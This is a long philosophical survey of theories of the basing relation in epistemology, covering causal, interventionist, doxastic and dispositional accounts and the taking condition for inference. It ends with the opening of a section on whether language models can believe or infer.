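Turri begins his 2011 account by arguing that reasons must be causes. If you learned that eyewitness testimony had made no difference to whether, or how strongly, a juror believes the defendant guilty, you would conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Something must also explain why a person believes for one available reason and not another. Butch, a master butcher, can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. He sees that a slab weighs about 25 pounds and that the scale reads 25. If he forms his belief for only one of these reasons, it cannot be a brute fact which one it was. Causation explains both points, and Turri argues that no non-causal account proposed so far does.

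He separates good causal chains from deviant ones by distinguishing an outcome that *manifests* a disposition from one that merely happens because of it. When a baby knocks a glass off the table and it breaks, the breaking manifests the glass's fragility. Suppose instead that a guest knocks off a carafe, and the host catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe stays intact because it is fragile, but its staying intact does not manifest its fragility.

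On Turri's account, a person believes something for a given reason exactly when that reason causes the belief and this causing manifests one or more of her cognitive traits. By cognitive traits he means her habits of forming or keeping beliefs in particular circumstances, such as taking experience at face value, trusting what people say, and reasoning by *modus ponens* (from "if p then q" and "p" to "q"). Fallacious habits count too, so the account allows for believing on the basis of a bad inference.

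One link in Al's chain does manifest a cognitive trait, since he habitually believes that he is in pain when he feels pain. Turri replies that the whole relation, from the belief about Sylvia to the belief about the leg, would have to manifest a trait, and Al has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain. Turri compares Al's case to that of a fan who sees the baseball player Ken Griffey make a spectacular catch, starts training because of it, and one day makes a spectacular catch himself. Griffey's athleticism helped cause the fan's catch, but the fan's catch does not manifest Griffey's athleticism.

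Turri leaves manifestation undefined because, he says, everyone can already sort such cases. That defence is fair only if the cases are easy to sort, and Ye offers one that isn't. Joe runs whenever he believes that he is late for class, and whenever he runs he believes that he is running. He therefore has a habit of believing that he is running when he believes that he is late. His lateness is not his reason for believing that he is running, but the causal relation seems to manifest a habit of the kind Turri describes. The same problem arises if we change Plantinga's case so that Al spills his tea every time he sees Sylvia. He then regularly comes to believe that his leg hurts after seeing her, but seeing her is still not his reason for believing it.

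Turri could answer that these habits are not *cognitive*, because they work through running and spilling. Ye replies that this would also rule out ordinary inference, which works through physical activity in the brain. Her reply is too quick, because inference plausibly consists in that brain activity, while running is a further thing Joe does. But Turri would have to add this distinction, since his definition of a cognitive trait mentions only patterns of belief. The distinction is also close to the one between internal and external causes that Korcz could not make precise.

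### Interventions

McCain looks for the answer in a general theory of causation. On the theory he adopts from the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if an *intervention* on X would change Y. An intervention changes one factor as an ideal experiment would: it overrides the factor's usual causes and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor. McCain uses two further notions:

- X is a *direct cause* of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other relevant factor stays fixed at some value.
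- X is an *actual cause* of Y if changing X from the value it really has would change Y, while the direct causes of Y that lie off the route from X stay fixed. They may stay at their real values, or at any others that would have left Y as it is.

He illustrates the difference with a fire. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but the wiring short-circuits and the spark starts a fire. The spark is both an actual cause and a direct cause of the fire. The short circuit is an actual cause, because there would have been no fire without it, but it is not a direct cause, because once the spark is held fixed, the state of the wiring makes no difference. The device is not an actual cause of this fire, but it is a direct cause in the technical sense, because in a room without a spark, whether there was a fire would depend on whether the device worked.

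According to McCain, a person's belief that p at a time t is based on her reasons R if and only if, at t:

1. each reason r in R is a direct cause of her believing that p;
2. each r in R is an actual cause of her believing that p; and
3. if interventions removed every other direct cause of the belief and left R as it is, she would still believe that p.

Let B be 1 if she holds the belief and 0 if she does not, and let z₁, …, zₘ be the other direct causes. The third condition then comes to

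B(r₁, …, rₙ; z₁ = 0, …, zₘ = 0) = 1

with each r at its actual value. The reasons in R must also be good enough, taken together, to justify believing p.

Al's belief that he sees Sylvia fails the first condition, so it is not a basis for his belief about his leg. If we hold the scalding of his leg fixed and change whether he believes that he sees Sylvia, his belief about his leg stays the same. His belief about Sylvia is like the short circuit, and the pain, which meets all three conditions, is like the spark.

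The account also covers beliefs that have both a good and a bad cause. Suppose that Barry's marks and his hope for an A now both lead him to expect one, and that either would be enough on its own. He would still expect an A without the marks, so a simple counterfactual test implies that they are not a cause. McCain's second condition allows the hope to be removed first, since the marks alone would have sustained the belief. Once the hope is removed, whether Barry expects an A depends on his marks. The third condition also holds, so Barry bases his belief on his marks. McCain thinks this result is important because wishes and other suspect influences probably play some part in a great many beliefs.

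Requiring direct causes has a drawback, however, because it means that McCain's basing relation is not *transitive*. Sally believes p and "if p then q", and infers q. She also believes "if q then t", and from this and q she infers t. Her belief that p is a direct cause of her belief that q, because if she stopped believing p while everything else stayed fixed, she would no longer infer q. Her belief that q is a direct cause of her belief that t for the same reason. But if she stopped believing p while still believing q and "if q then t", she would still believe t, so her belief that p is not a direct cause of her belief that t. She therefore bases q on p, and t on q, but she does not base t on p.

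This seems wrong about many ordinary reasons. If Anna adds up her marks, concludes that her average is above the threshold, and infers from this that she will get an A, on McCain's account she does not base her expectation of an A on her marks. Ye takes it as obvious that a person who goes from "p and q and r" to "p and q", and then to "p", bases the last belief on the first. McCain answers that the justification still depends on the earlier steps. Sally's belief that t is justified only if her belief that q is, and the justification of that belief depends on p.

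Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, objects that this answer starts a regress, since every justified belief would then need further justified beliefs to support it. But McCain requires only that the *beliefs* among a person's reasons be justified. Al's pain is not a belief and needs no justification, so a chain of reasons can end there. McCain could also preserve the ordinary way of talking by saying that Sally *indirectly* bases t on p, because a chain of basing relations connects them. Al's belief about his leg would still not be based, even indirectly, on his belief about Sylvia, because it is based on his pain, and nobody feels pain on the basis of a reason.

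Flowerree's other objection is that evidence would never be a direct cause of belief, so nobody would ever base a belief on it. Evidence does not usually produce a belief on its own. Something first makes a person consider the question, then the evidence makes it seem to her that p, and then she believes what seems to her to be so. If how things seem to her and her disposition to believe accordingly are held fixed, changing the evidence does not change what she believes. In Al's case, its seeming to him that his leg hurts could be inserted between the pain and the belief.

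McCain can reply that which factors to include depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and that the factors relevant to basing are mainly mental states that could justify or undermine the belief. But how things seem to a person may well be such a state, and it would then have to be included. Whether a cause counts as "direct" depends on how finely one divides up the mind, and McCain's definition gives no rule for that.

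McCain and Turri also disagree about whether a belief can be based on reasons that cause it through a malfunction. McCain imagines that Sally has good reasons for p, and that they directly cause her to believe p, but through a bizarre neural route. He thinks she bases her belief on her reasons because they cause it, however strangely her neurons behave. For Turri the route would matter, because a random quirk does not manifest any habit of hers. Turri's answer seems better where the route is a one-off accident, because the fault then has nothing to do with what her reasons support and could as easily have connected them to a belief about football.

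### A belief that makes the reason effective

Ye thinks that an account of basing should explain *why* a reason leads to a belief, whereas all these accounts describe *how* it does, whether directly, internally or habitually. On her account, published in 2020, a person's belief that p is based on a reason R if and only if R causes the belief because the person believes that R supports p.

The second "because" is also causal, so one cause makes something else a cause. Ye explains this with the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse or pressing its key *triggers* a movement of the cursor. The engineers who built the computer *structured* it so that this would happen. Similarly, the belief that R supports p structures the mind so that R can trigger the belief that p.

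Al does not believe that seeing Sylvia supports the claim that his leg hurts, so no such belief explains why seeing her led him to believe that it hurts. Joe does not think that being late is evidence that he is running. The perspiring man does have a belief about support, but Ye treats it only as another trigger alongside his thought about the heat. Her account also provides the distinction needed in the astronomy textbook example. A person's reasons are the triggers, and the background assumptions that let them count as reasons for that person are structuring causes. McCain, by contrast, is willing to count Sally's recognition of *modus ponens* among her reasons.

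Ye also gives an account of *proper* basing, on which a belief is properly based if the belief about support is itself justified. Miss Improper's belief about support is not justified, since she got it from tea leaves, and neither is Mr Lacy's, since he thinks that any two statements support any third. Ye also considers a detective who learns that his coffee contained a drug that imperceptibly damages people's reasoning. The fingerprints still point to the same suspect, perhaps as reliably as ever, but he no longer seems entitled to his conclusion. Ye explains that he can no longer justifiably believe that the fingerprints support it. She therefore requires a belief about support and not just a disposition to go from the fingerprints to the verdict, because that disposition may remain reliable.

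If every belief about support needed a further reason, and a further belief about how that reason supports it, the regress would never end. Ye stops it at basic rules such as *modus ponens*, which she thinks people can be justified in believing without basing the belief on anything.

A small change to Plantinga's case raises a problem for Ye's definition. Suppose Al has scalded himself in front of Sylvia so often that he believes seeing her is good evidence that his leg hurts. This belief makes him so nervous that seeing her now makes him drop his cup. He sees her, spills the tea, feels the pain and believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia caused his belief about his leg, and it did so because he believes that the first supports the second. Ye's definition therefore implies that Sylvia is his reason. But he drew no conclusion from seeing her, and his reason for believing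 that his leg hurts is the same as in Plantinga's case. Ye could require that the belief about support do its structuring *in the right way*, but all these accounts were meant to replace that phrase.

### Giving up the belief when the reason goes

As Bondy describes them, dispositional accounts hold roughly that a person bases a belief on a reason if and only if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief if she loses the reason. This definition leaves out the causal chain. Ian Evans developed the idea in 2013. Silva and Oliveira find a related idea in an earlier paper by Thomas Kelly, who held that the conditions under which someone would keep believing something show what the belief is based on.

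This test gives the quickest answer about Al. He would still believe that his leg hurt if he learned that the woman was not Sylvia, but not if the pain stopped. The test also gives the same answer as Goldman about the superstitious lawyer, who would go on believing in his client's innocence if someone found a mistake in the complicated reasoning, because he would still rely on the cards.

It is less clear what counts as losing a reason. Tolliver's student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she forgot the period, she would still believe what she did about the length, so the test gives the right result. If a stopwatch showed that her figure for the period was wrong, she would start to doubt the length as well, and the test would wrongly imply that she based her belief about the length on her belief about the period. Beliefs with two sufficient reasons are another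 difficulty, since a person who loses one of the reasons may not revise her belief at all.

Dispositions can be deviant too. Wilt's malfunction might make his prediction about the Patriots disappear whenever he stops believing that the lettuce has wilted, yet his belief about the lettuce would still not be his reason for the prediction. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, argues against philosophers who use dispositions only to rule out deviant chains. He proposes to start from the relation between propositional and doxastic justification, since basing distinguishes them, and to build a dispositional account from there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in 2023 he also used dispositional accounts to defend evidentialism, arguing roughly that it takes evidence to move a person to believe.

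Tests of this kind can exclude even a good reason that the person has. McCain holds that people are justified in believing that things are as they appear because this best explains the appearances. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his book on the subject gives the example of someone who seems to see two birds and two squirrels on the deck. The best explanation is that the animals are there, and it follows that there are four of them.

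McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, objects that even if this is a good reason, people do not ordinarily base their beliefs on it. Most people are not disposed to recognise such explanatory considerations, let alone give them a prominent role when forming beliefs without reflection. McAllister concludes that if McCain is right about what justifies these beliefs, they are ordinarily not properly based on what justifies them.

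The objection is strong against the general philosophical argument. A person who read that a lifelong dream would explain her impressions just as well would probably go on believing in the squirrels. The objection is weaker against particular explanations, because she would change her mind at once if someone showed her a hidden projector. McCain could also adapt a point from his earlier paper, where he says that when Sally sees a red patch, her experience is her only reason for believing that there is one. He could say the same here, and add that the explanatory facts make the experience a good reason but need not be part of her basis. The dispute would then be about whether a person who properly bases a belief on a reason must be sensitive to what makes the reason good.

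### Beliefs that have outlived their evidence

Anna's marks both produced her belief and sustain it. A reason can do one without the other, and the accounts differ on which matters. As Schönherr states it, the thesis that all causal accounts share is that a reason must be part of the belief's causal *history*. That would let a reason count as a basis long after it had stopped having any effect. Moser requires a sustaining cause. McCain's conditions apply at a particular time, so the same belief can be based on a hope in March and on exam marks in June.

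The choice matters when the believer has forgotten her evidence, as most people have for their belief that tigers are native to Asia. Goldman used such cases in 2001. One response is that the belief is still based on whatever first produced it, perhaps a book read in childhood. This fits the idea that a good education leaves people with justified beliefs. But if producing a belief were enough to make something its basis, a belief that began as a wish would always be based on that wish, even after the believer had found excellent evidence and forgotten the wish.

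The alternative is to find something that sustains the belief now. McCain has to do this, because a state that no longer exists cannot be a direct cause today. Defenders of a dispositional account have to do it too, because nobody can be disposed to respond to losing what she has already lost. Korcz suggested the feeling of being sure, backed by its good track record. That feeling may well sustain the belief, but few people have ever considered its track record, and McAllister's objection applies to that record as much as to explanations of appearances.

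*Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Arizona, holds that basing is causal for some beliefs but not for others. When a person deliberates and reaches a conclusion, her reasons cause it. The dissertation treats her background beliefs as contents of one large mental state and denies that they sustain each other. To say that one of them is based on another is to say how her thinking and behaviour would differ if she lacked the other. For example, she might base "there are no wild tigers in Kenya" on "tigers are native to Asia" although neither belief causes the other. The view leaves open what the belief about Asia is based on if she has nothing left that would make her doubt it.

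### A demon that changes only the basis

If basing is a matter of causes, a person could be wrong about the basis of every belief he has. Jonathan Schaffer's debasing demon of 2010 exploits this possibility. Descartes' demon threatens knowledge by making beliefs false, so it fails against "I exist", which nobody can falsely believe. Schaffer's demon leaves beliefs true and reasons good, and changes only what the beliefs are based on. Its victim might believe he has hands because of a blind guess, without realizing it. The demon can also do this to his belief that he exists, since he could be wrong about his reason for believing it.

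As Silva and Oliveira note, the argument assumes that knowledge requires justified belief and that a justified belief must be based on the reasons that justify it. Anyone who thinks that some beliefs are justified without a basis can resist the argument for those beliefs. If the belief that one exists is among them, it has no basis for the demon to alter. The argument still applies to beliefs about the victim's hands or a defendant's guilt.

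Bondy and Carter replied in 2018 that the debasing demon is impossible. The doxastic account supports a short argument for that conclusion. To hide what it has done, the demon must make its victim think he believes he has hands because he can see them. But anyone who thinks this takes what he sees to be a good reason for his belief. On the doxastic account, that is enough to make it his reason, so the deception would restore the basis the demon was trying to remove. This reply fits Bondy and Carter's view of the lawyer who works for brain scientists. They take her belief to be based on her evidence, although the evidence cannot affect it.

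McCain's account allows for the demon, which need only stop the victim's visual experience from being a cause of his belief. Ye's account does too, because she requires that the reason cause the belief, in addition to requiring a belief about support. Turri gives an example that favours both accounts. Martin, worn out by months of looking for an academic job, judges that he has two good reasons to believe that there is life elsewhere in the universe: there is water under the surface of Mars, and the conditions for life are abundant everywhere. He neither forgets nor rejects the first reason, but he is so exhausted that it has no effect on him, and he believes only because of the second. Turri thinks this is irrational but possible. If he is right, a person can judge a reason to be good without believing for that reason, and the short argument against the demon fails.

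## Must the believer treat the reason as a reason? 2008 to 2024

Turri's exhausted Martin judges that a reason is good, but it has no effect on what he believes. It also seems possible for one thought to cause another without the thinker treating the first as a reason for the second. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, imagines a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then thinks "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first judgment regularly and directly causes the second, but he does not infer the suffering from the fun. The transition is an *association*, which happens because of a learned link between two thoughts and not because one supports the other.

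This case is awkward for causal accounts because one belief causes the other without an intervening accident like the spilt tea. McCain can exclude it only because his definition is limited to good reasons, and having fun is not evidence of suffering. Turri's account allows for bad reasons, and the depressive seems to have a habit of forming one belief in response to the other. The case seems to fall short of basing because he doesn't regard his fun as a reason to believe anything about suffering.

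### Being answerable for a belief

In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good* (2008), Leite argues that a person who bases a belief on something must regard it as a reason for that belief. He starts from the fact that people can decide what to believe by weighing reasons, which is why it makes sense to praise or criticise them for their beliefs.

Leite compares this with action. Two friends are having dinner in a noisy restaurant. One leaves the table and tells the other to finish her dessert. He doesn't hear her, but he eats it anyway. He had her permission, but he is still open to criticism because he didn't know he had it. Leite thinks that someone who draws a conclusion without taking her premises to support it is open to criticism in the same way, even if they do support it, because as far as she can tell, she is guessing.

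Leite also imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles. When someone asks why he thinks so, he mentions the holes and collapsed tunnels. But when she asks whether these are a good reason to believe in moles, he replies that he has no views on that. This is so bizarre that it is hard to see his first answer as an attempt to give a reason. The example works best as a point about *stating* a reason, which commits the speaker to thinking it a good one. It does not show that people think all their operative reasons are good. Korcz's Wiley, who based his belief about the roadrunner on a blur, would not have mentioned the blur if asked.

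Boghossian makes a similar demand on inference, which he treats as a plausible special case of basing. His *taking condition* is that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. He applies it to conscious reasoning, even when it is quick and easy, such as when someone remembers on waking that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. She reasons with the aim of finding out what her other beliefs support.

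Boghossian thinks the condition also explains two puzzling facts. The first is that a scientist need not mind being told that his premises make his conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, whereas a mathematician should be alarmed. They may have moved between thoughts in the same way, but they took their premises to give different kinds of support. The second is that it seems impossible, and not just reckless, for an ordinary person to infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic in one step, even though it follows from them by an extremely long proof. Boghossian thinks this is because she could not see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof.

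He adds the taking condition to a causal account. The taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way, so he does not claim to have solved the problem of deviant causal chains.

*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for accounts of inference, modelled on Moore's paradox. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. It seems just as absurd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so", and the paper proposes that a good account of inference must explain why. This is a fairer starting point than the taking condition, because people who disagree about whether inference involves "taking" can still agree that the remark is absurd.

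### The tortoise

The simplest reading of the taking condition is that the person *believes* that her premises support her conclusion. Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, published in 1895, shows what can go wrong with this. Mr Ponens's argument about the Spurs will serve as the example:

- (A) If the Spurs play the Pistons, the Spurs will win.
- (B) The Spurs will play the Pistons.
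- (Z) The Spurs will win.

The tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept something further:

- (C) If A and B are true, then Z is true.

The tortoise agrees and adds C to his list of premises. He now has three premises instead of two, and he can ask why A, B and C together should make him accept Z. Achilles has to offer D, "If A, B and C are true, then Z is true", and the tortoise adds that to the list as well. If Pₙ stands for everything that he has accepted by stage n, then

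Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∧ (Pₙ → Z)

where → means "if … then". This can go on for ever. The tortoise never lacks adequate premises, because A and B were enough to entail Z from the start. He just never draws the conclusion, and giving him another premise doesn't make him draw it.

If every inference needed a further premise saying that the existing premises support the conclusion, no one could complete an inference. Leite replies that the belief about support is not a premise. Someone who sees litmus paper turn red and infers that the solution is acidic relies on the belief that red litmus paper is good evidence of acid, but her premise is only that the paper turned red. Leite points out that if she gives the red paper as her reason, it makes sense to ask her whether red paper supports her conclusion. It would make no sense to ask whether "the paper is red, and red paper supports the conclusion" supports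 the conclusion, because that was not the reason she gave.

This stops the regress, but it does not explain what makes one belief a premise and another a background belief. Leite acknowledges that the usual causal tests do not distinguish the two. The person with the litmus paper would give up her conclusion if she stopped believing that the paper was red, and also if she stopped believing that red paper indicates acid. He thinks he need not explain the difference because it is obvious in particular cases, such as when a student uses the rules of a proof system to get from one line to the next.

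Boghossian objects that a premise is presumably a belief on which the conclusion is based, while a background belief plays some other part. Anyone who uses this distinction to explain basing therefore assumes what they set out to explain. The objection would be decisive against a definition of basing, but Leite claims only that basing *requires* a belief about support, which could be true even if nobody could define basing. Ye does offer a definition, but she separates the two kinds of belief by distinguishing triggering from structuring causes, without mentioning basing.

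Leite accepts that very young children and most animals have no beliefs about what supports what. This does not trouble him, because adults may well be capable of a kind of justification that dogs and two-year-olds are not. But he also says that a belief can be based on something only if the believer regards it as a reason. If so, a dog never believes anything for a reason, which is harder to accept than the claim that a dog is never a responsible believer.

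### Boghossian's answers to the regress

Boghossian doesn't think taking can be a belief about premises and conclusions, partly because of the difficulty about young children that Tolliver's account also faced. In his example, a child playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. The child reasons that his friend would not have left it by his hiding place, so he must be behind the hedge.

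Boghossian also rejects the proposal that the child takes the bicycle as his reason if and only if he would mention it if someone asked him. What a person would say may be very good evidence of what his reason was, but it cannot *make* something his reason, because a reason must have had an effect on him at the time.

A more promising idea is that to infer is to follow a rule, such as *modus ponens*. Someone who follows the rule "Answer every email at once" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to include taking something as a reason. But if she follows the rule by having it in mind, it seems she must infer from the rule and the email's arrival that she should answer it now. If all inference is rule-following and all rule-following requires inference, neither can begin.

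One response is that she is merely disposed to do what the rule requires. Boghossian replies that the rule is supposed to explain why she has that disposition, and that without it nothing distinguishes her inference from the depressive's association. Another response is that part of her brain applies the rule without her being aware of it. He allows that this may be true of fast, automatic thinking, but denies that it describes reasoning a person does herself.

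Titus and Carter (2024), in *What the tortoise should do*, report that Boghossian therefore treats rule-following as primitive, meaning that it can't be analysed further. They object that this leaves basing as mysterious as before. That seems right, since calling rule-following primitive avoids the regress but does not explain how people avoid it.

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) gives a better answer, which treats the regress as two problems. The first is how a person comes to take her premises to support her conclusion, if not by a previous inference. In basic cases, he says, she has an intuition that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too. The second is how this taking leads her to the conclusion, if not by a further inference. He compares her to a tennis player who intends to use his backhand if the ball comes to his left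 and his forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls each stroke without his having to infer anything from it.

The tennis player shows that a general attitude can guide someone without a further inference, so the regress is not inevitable. But the example doesn't explain what guidance is. The player's intention could also make him so nervous that his arm jerked into a backhand, and then it would have caused the stroke without guiding it. Boghossian says that the intention *rationally controls* the stroke. This is true in the ordinary case, but that control is what needs explaining. He has shown that the taking condition is coherent, but he hasn't fully explained how anyone satisfies it. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) is more critical of such answers, both those that require the reasoner to believe that her premises support her conclusion and those that require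 a taking that is not a belief.

Most everyday inferences involve no conscious thought about whether the premises support the conclusion. Boghossian says that the reasoner then tacitly takes them to support it, much as someone using a phone follows instructions she once had to think about. He includes children's inferences because children understand "so" early. He conjectures that they acquire some notion of what follows from what at three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. He excludes animals and machines because he wants to study inference in a sense that allows people to hold the reasoner responsible for it. He chooses this sense at the outset, so excluding animals doesn't show that they never believe anything for a reason in some weaker sense.

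### Neta: making a reason one's own

In *Basing Is Conjuring*, a conference draft of the account he published in 2019, Neta tries to connect the believer's view of her reason more closely with the reason's effect. He wants his account to cover beliefs and other *rationally determinable conditions*, which are conditions that someone can be in for a reason, such as emotions, intentions, preferences, choices and actions.

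In Neta's main example, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and believes that it is a Chinese Crested, because she remembers that dogs of that breed look like that. A brilliant statistician who can read her mind then tells her that her evidence does not support her conclusion. She has no new reason to doubt any of the evidence, and no separate reason to think that the dog belongs to another breed. Even so, her belief is no longer justified. Neta calls this *side defeat*, because it attacks the connection between the reason and the belief. He thinks that an account of basing should explain why it is possible.

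Neta argues that So-Hyun could still believe that her evidence supports her conclusion and yet suffer side defeat, if she had good evidence that her opinion about the dog did not respond to her evidence at all. So we cannot explain her defeat simply by saying that the statistician undermines that belief. Nor can we explain it just by saying that she now has reason to distrust her disposition to go from the evidence to the conclusion, because she might have excellent grounds for thinking, wrongly, that some other disposition produced her belief. In that case, a reason to distrust the real one would give her no reason to change her mind.

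Neta's own formula, slightly simplified, is that R is the reason for which a person A is in a condition C if and only if:

1. A singles out in thought an explanatory relation between R and her being in C, and thinks of that relation as what justifies her being in C; and
2. *in virtue of* this, R is a reason why A is in C.

The published version puts the same idea in terms of dispositions. Basing is exercising a disposition, and the person represents that very exercise as justifying. This representation is part of what makes the exercise the one it is.

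The order of explanation in the second clause matters. Neta adapts a case from Donald Davidson in which a climber wants to let go of a rope and let his companion fall. The desire makes him so nervous that he lets go. He may, because of this, think of his desire as justifying what he did. But the desire does not make him let go in virtue of that thought, so it is not the reason for which he lets go.

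For Ye, a belief about support *causes* the reason to have its effect, which leaves room for another deviant causal chain. Neta's "in virtue of" is not causal. On his view, the thought brings the relation into existence by referring to it, as a registrar marries two people by saying "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife". The comparison does not help Neta much, because law and custom explain how the registrar's words can marry people, whereas he identifies nothing that would explain how a thought about a reason could make the reason effective.

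He believes that anyone who can understand an ordinary question about someone's reasons, such as why the chicken crossed the road, has the concept that basing requires. That includes fairly young children, but he doesn't know whether it includes infants who cannot yet talk. He is tempted to say that a fly moves towards the light without doing so for a reason, though he doesn't object if others describe the fly differently.

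### Titus and Carter: using what one thinks

Titus and Carter argue that all these accounts face the same dilemma. Accounts that describe basing in general causal or counterfactual terms fail to exclude what Titus and Carter call "widgets", mechanisms that produce a belief without the person appreciating any reason for it. If an account adds a belief, a rule or a representation, the addition might be just another widget, which doesn't help, or it might work because the person treats *it* as supporting her conclusion, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

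Their example against Turri is not very persuasive. Someone takes a drug because she expects it to make her a committed runner. The drug makes her believe that running is the most important pastime for her health and directs her natural determination towards running. They say that her belief manifests her traits without being based on her expectation. Turri can reply that his definition refers only to habits of *forming beliefs*, and that determination is not one of them.

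Titus and Carter have a better example against McCain. Someone outside on a cold day wants to get warm and believes that she will. People who want to get warm usually find a way, so her desire may be good evidence for her belief. It may also directly cause the belief. But she might believe it because she appreciates that such desires are usually satisfied, or only because she wants it to be true, and McCain's conditions do not distinguish the two. Titus and Carter note that he allows a person's rule of inference to count as one of her reasons, which might separate the cases. They reply that the rule then faces the second half of their dilemma.

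Their own account starts from knowledge. To believe something is to aim at knowing it, and people can do this more or less competently. They compare a competent believer to the gymnast Simone Biles on a balance beam. She keeps adjusting to the feel of the beam and to changes in her centre of gravity, with no need for a separate thought about what crossing it requires. Her appreciation of what it takes to succeed is part of how she moves. In the same way, a person's appreciation of her reasons can be part of how she forms a belief. This leads to two definitions:

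- A person bases her belief that p on R if she uses what she thinks, R, in aiming to know p.
- She bases it *properly* if she uses R competently, in exercising a competence to know.

She must also use R in a way that is sensitive to her attitude towards it, since believing something and merely wanting it are different starting points. The tortoise should use A and B to come to know Z, and he does not need another premise to do so.

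The account fits several earlier cases. Miss Improper used the trial evidence to try to find out whether Mansour was guilty, so she based her verdict on it, but she used it incompetently. The depressive doesn't use the thought about his fun to find out anything. Titus and Carter also allow that people can gain knowledge by competently using false beliefs, as Ptolemaic astronomers did when they predicted the positions of the stars from a false theory.

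The word "use" is the difficulty, because a critic could ask what distinguishes using a belief from having a widget that takes it as input. Titus and Carter reply that saying what something is differs from saying what produces it. One can explain that a thermostat regulates temperature without describing its wiring. That is a fair reply, but an explanation of what a thermostat is also lets one recognise a thermostat. They admit that their account becomes less definite as cases get further from knowledge. If the link between two thoughts is weak enough, there may be no precise answer to whether one is based on the other.

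They do not work out what follows for infants and animals. But their account requires no concept of a reason and no belief about support, so it need not exclude any creature that can aim at knowledge and use its existing beliefs to gain it.

### Inference without taking

Other philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious brain processes could not satisfy it, but concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is. Philosophers who reject the condition need another way to distinguish inference from association.

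Hilary Kornblith has suggested that creatures reason when their representations interact on the basis of their content. His example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. If it learns from experience that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending when that animal approaches. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at pellets that roll past it as if they were flies. Boghossian answers that associations can depend on content too. In his example, a depressive thinks of suffering because his previous thought was about having fun.

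In 2018 Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed a criterion that depends on the *structure* of thoughts. On their account, a transition from one representation to another is a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

1. Both representations are discursive, meaning that they are built from parts as a sentence is built from words.
2. A rule built into the architecture of the mind leads from the first to the second because of how each is put together.
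3. No other factor intervenes and is responsible for the transition.

A pocket calculator can add without containing a statement of the rules of addition. Similarly, a mind with *modus ponens* built into it goes from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" without believing anything about *modus ponens*. The tortoise's regress cannot start, because the rule is never a premise. The rule also doesn't have to be a good one. If Mr Lacy's rule that any two statements yield any third were built into him, he would still be inferring, but his inferences would be bad. The third condition excludes Joe's case, because his belief that he was late caused his belief that he was running only by making him run.

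Titus and Carter would call such a rule a widget. They say that a mechanism that made the tortoise believe "q" whenever he believed "p" and "if p then q" would not solve Carroll's problem. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that following a built-in rule is an implicit form of taking. They reserve explicit taking for "rich" transitions, which the person is also disposed to endorse. This division seems reasonable, because a rule that works on the structure of all a person's thoughts is much more a part of how she thinks than a device that produces one peculiar belief. But it doesn't follow that anyone could criticise her for a transition she would not endorse.

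The account applies most easily to logic. Anna's expectation of an A depends on what she believes about marks and grades, and no purely formal rule leads from a belief about her marks to a belief about her grade. She would need a further belief, such as "if my average is above the threshold, I will get an A", before *modus ponens* could apply. The question for infants and animals is then whether their thoughts have this sentence-like structure. If so, they can infer without having any idea of a reason.

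In an account published in 2019, Cameron Buckner treats practical inference, the kind that leads to action, as a form of categorisation. His account does not require rules or sentence-like thoughts. Adult giraffes are dangerous prey, for example, but lions can learn when they can hunt one. A lion that meets a giraffe compares the situation with others it already knows. If it attacks because the situation resembles those in which hunting giraffes succeeds, then on Buckner's view the features that make the situations similar are the lion's reasons for attacking. Its judgment is good if those features are in fact correlated with success where it lives.

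On this account, animals and infants can have reasons without language, logic or beliefs about support. But similarity alone is not enough, because mere associations also spread from one stimulus to others like it. Kornblith's frog, for example, snaps at pellets because they resemble flies. Buckner therefore also cites evidence that animals can be sensitive to these assessments of similarity in a way that gives them some control over their judgments. A lion that held back when the resemblance was doubtful would differ from the frog. Even this would show only that the lion acts for a reason, and Buckner would need a further argument to show that it also *believes* something on the basis of one.

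## Can a language model believe or infer? Arguments from 2021 to 2026

A language model can give reasons fluently, but it is doubtful whether it has beliefs, or anything enough like beliefs, that could be based on those reasons. Buckner's lion, by contrast, may act for reasons even though it has no language to state them in.

### From representing to believing

In 2021 Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". On their view, a system that learns only to predict the next word reproduces patterns in its training text without representing what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words. Someone guessing the next word of a physics textbook would do better if they knew some physics.

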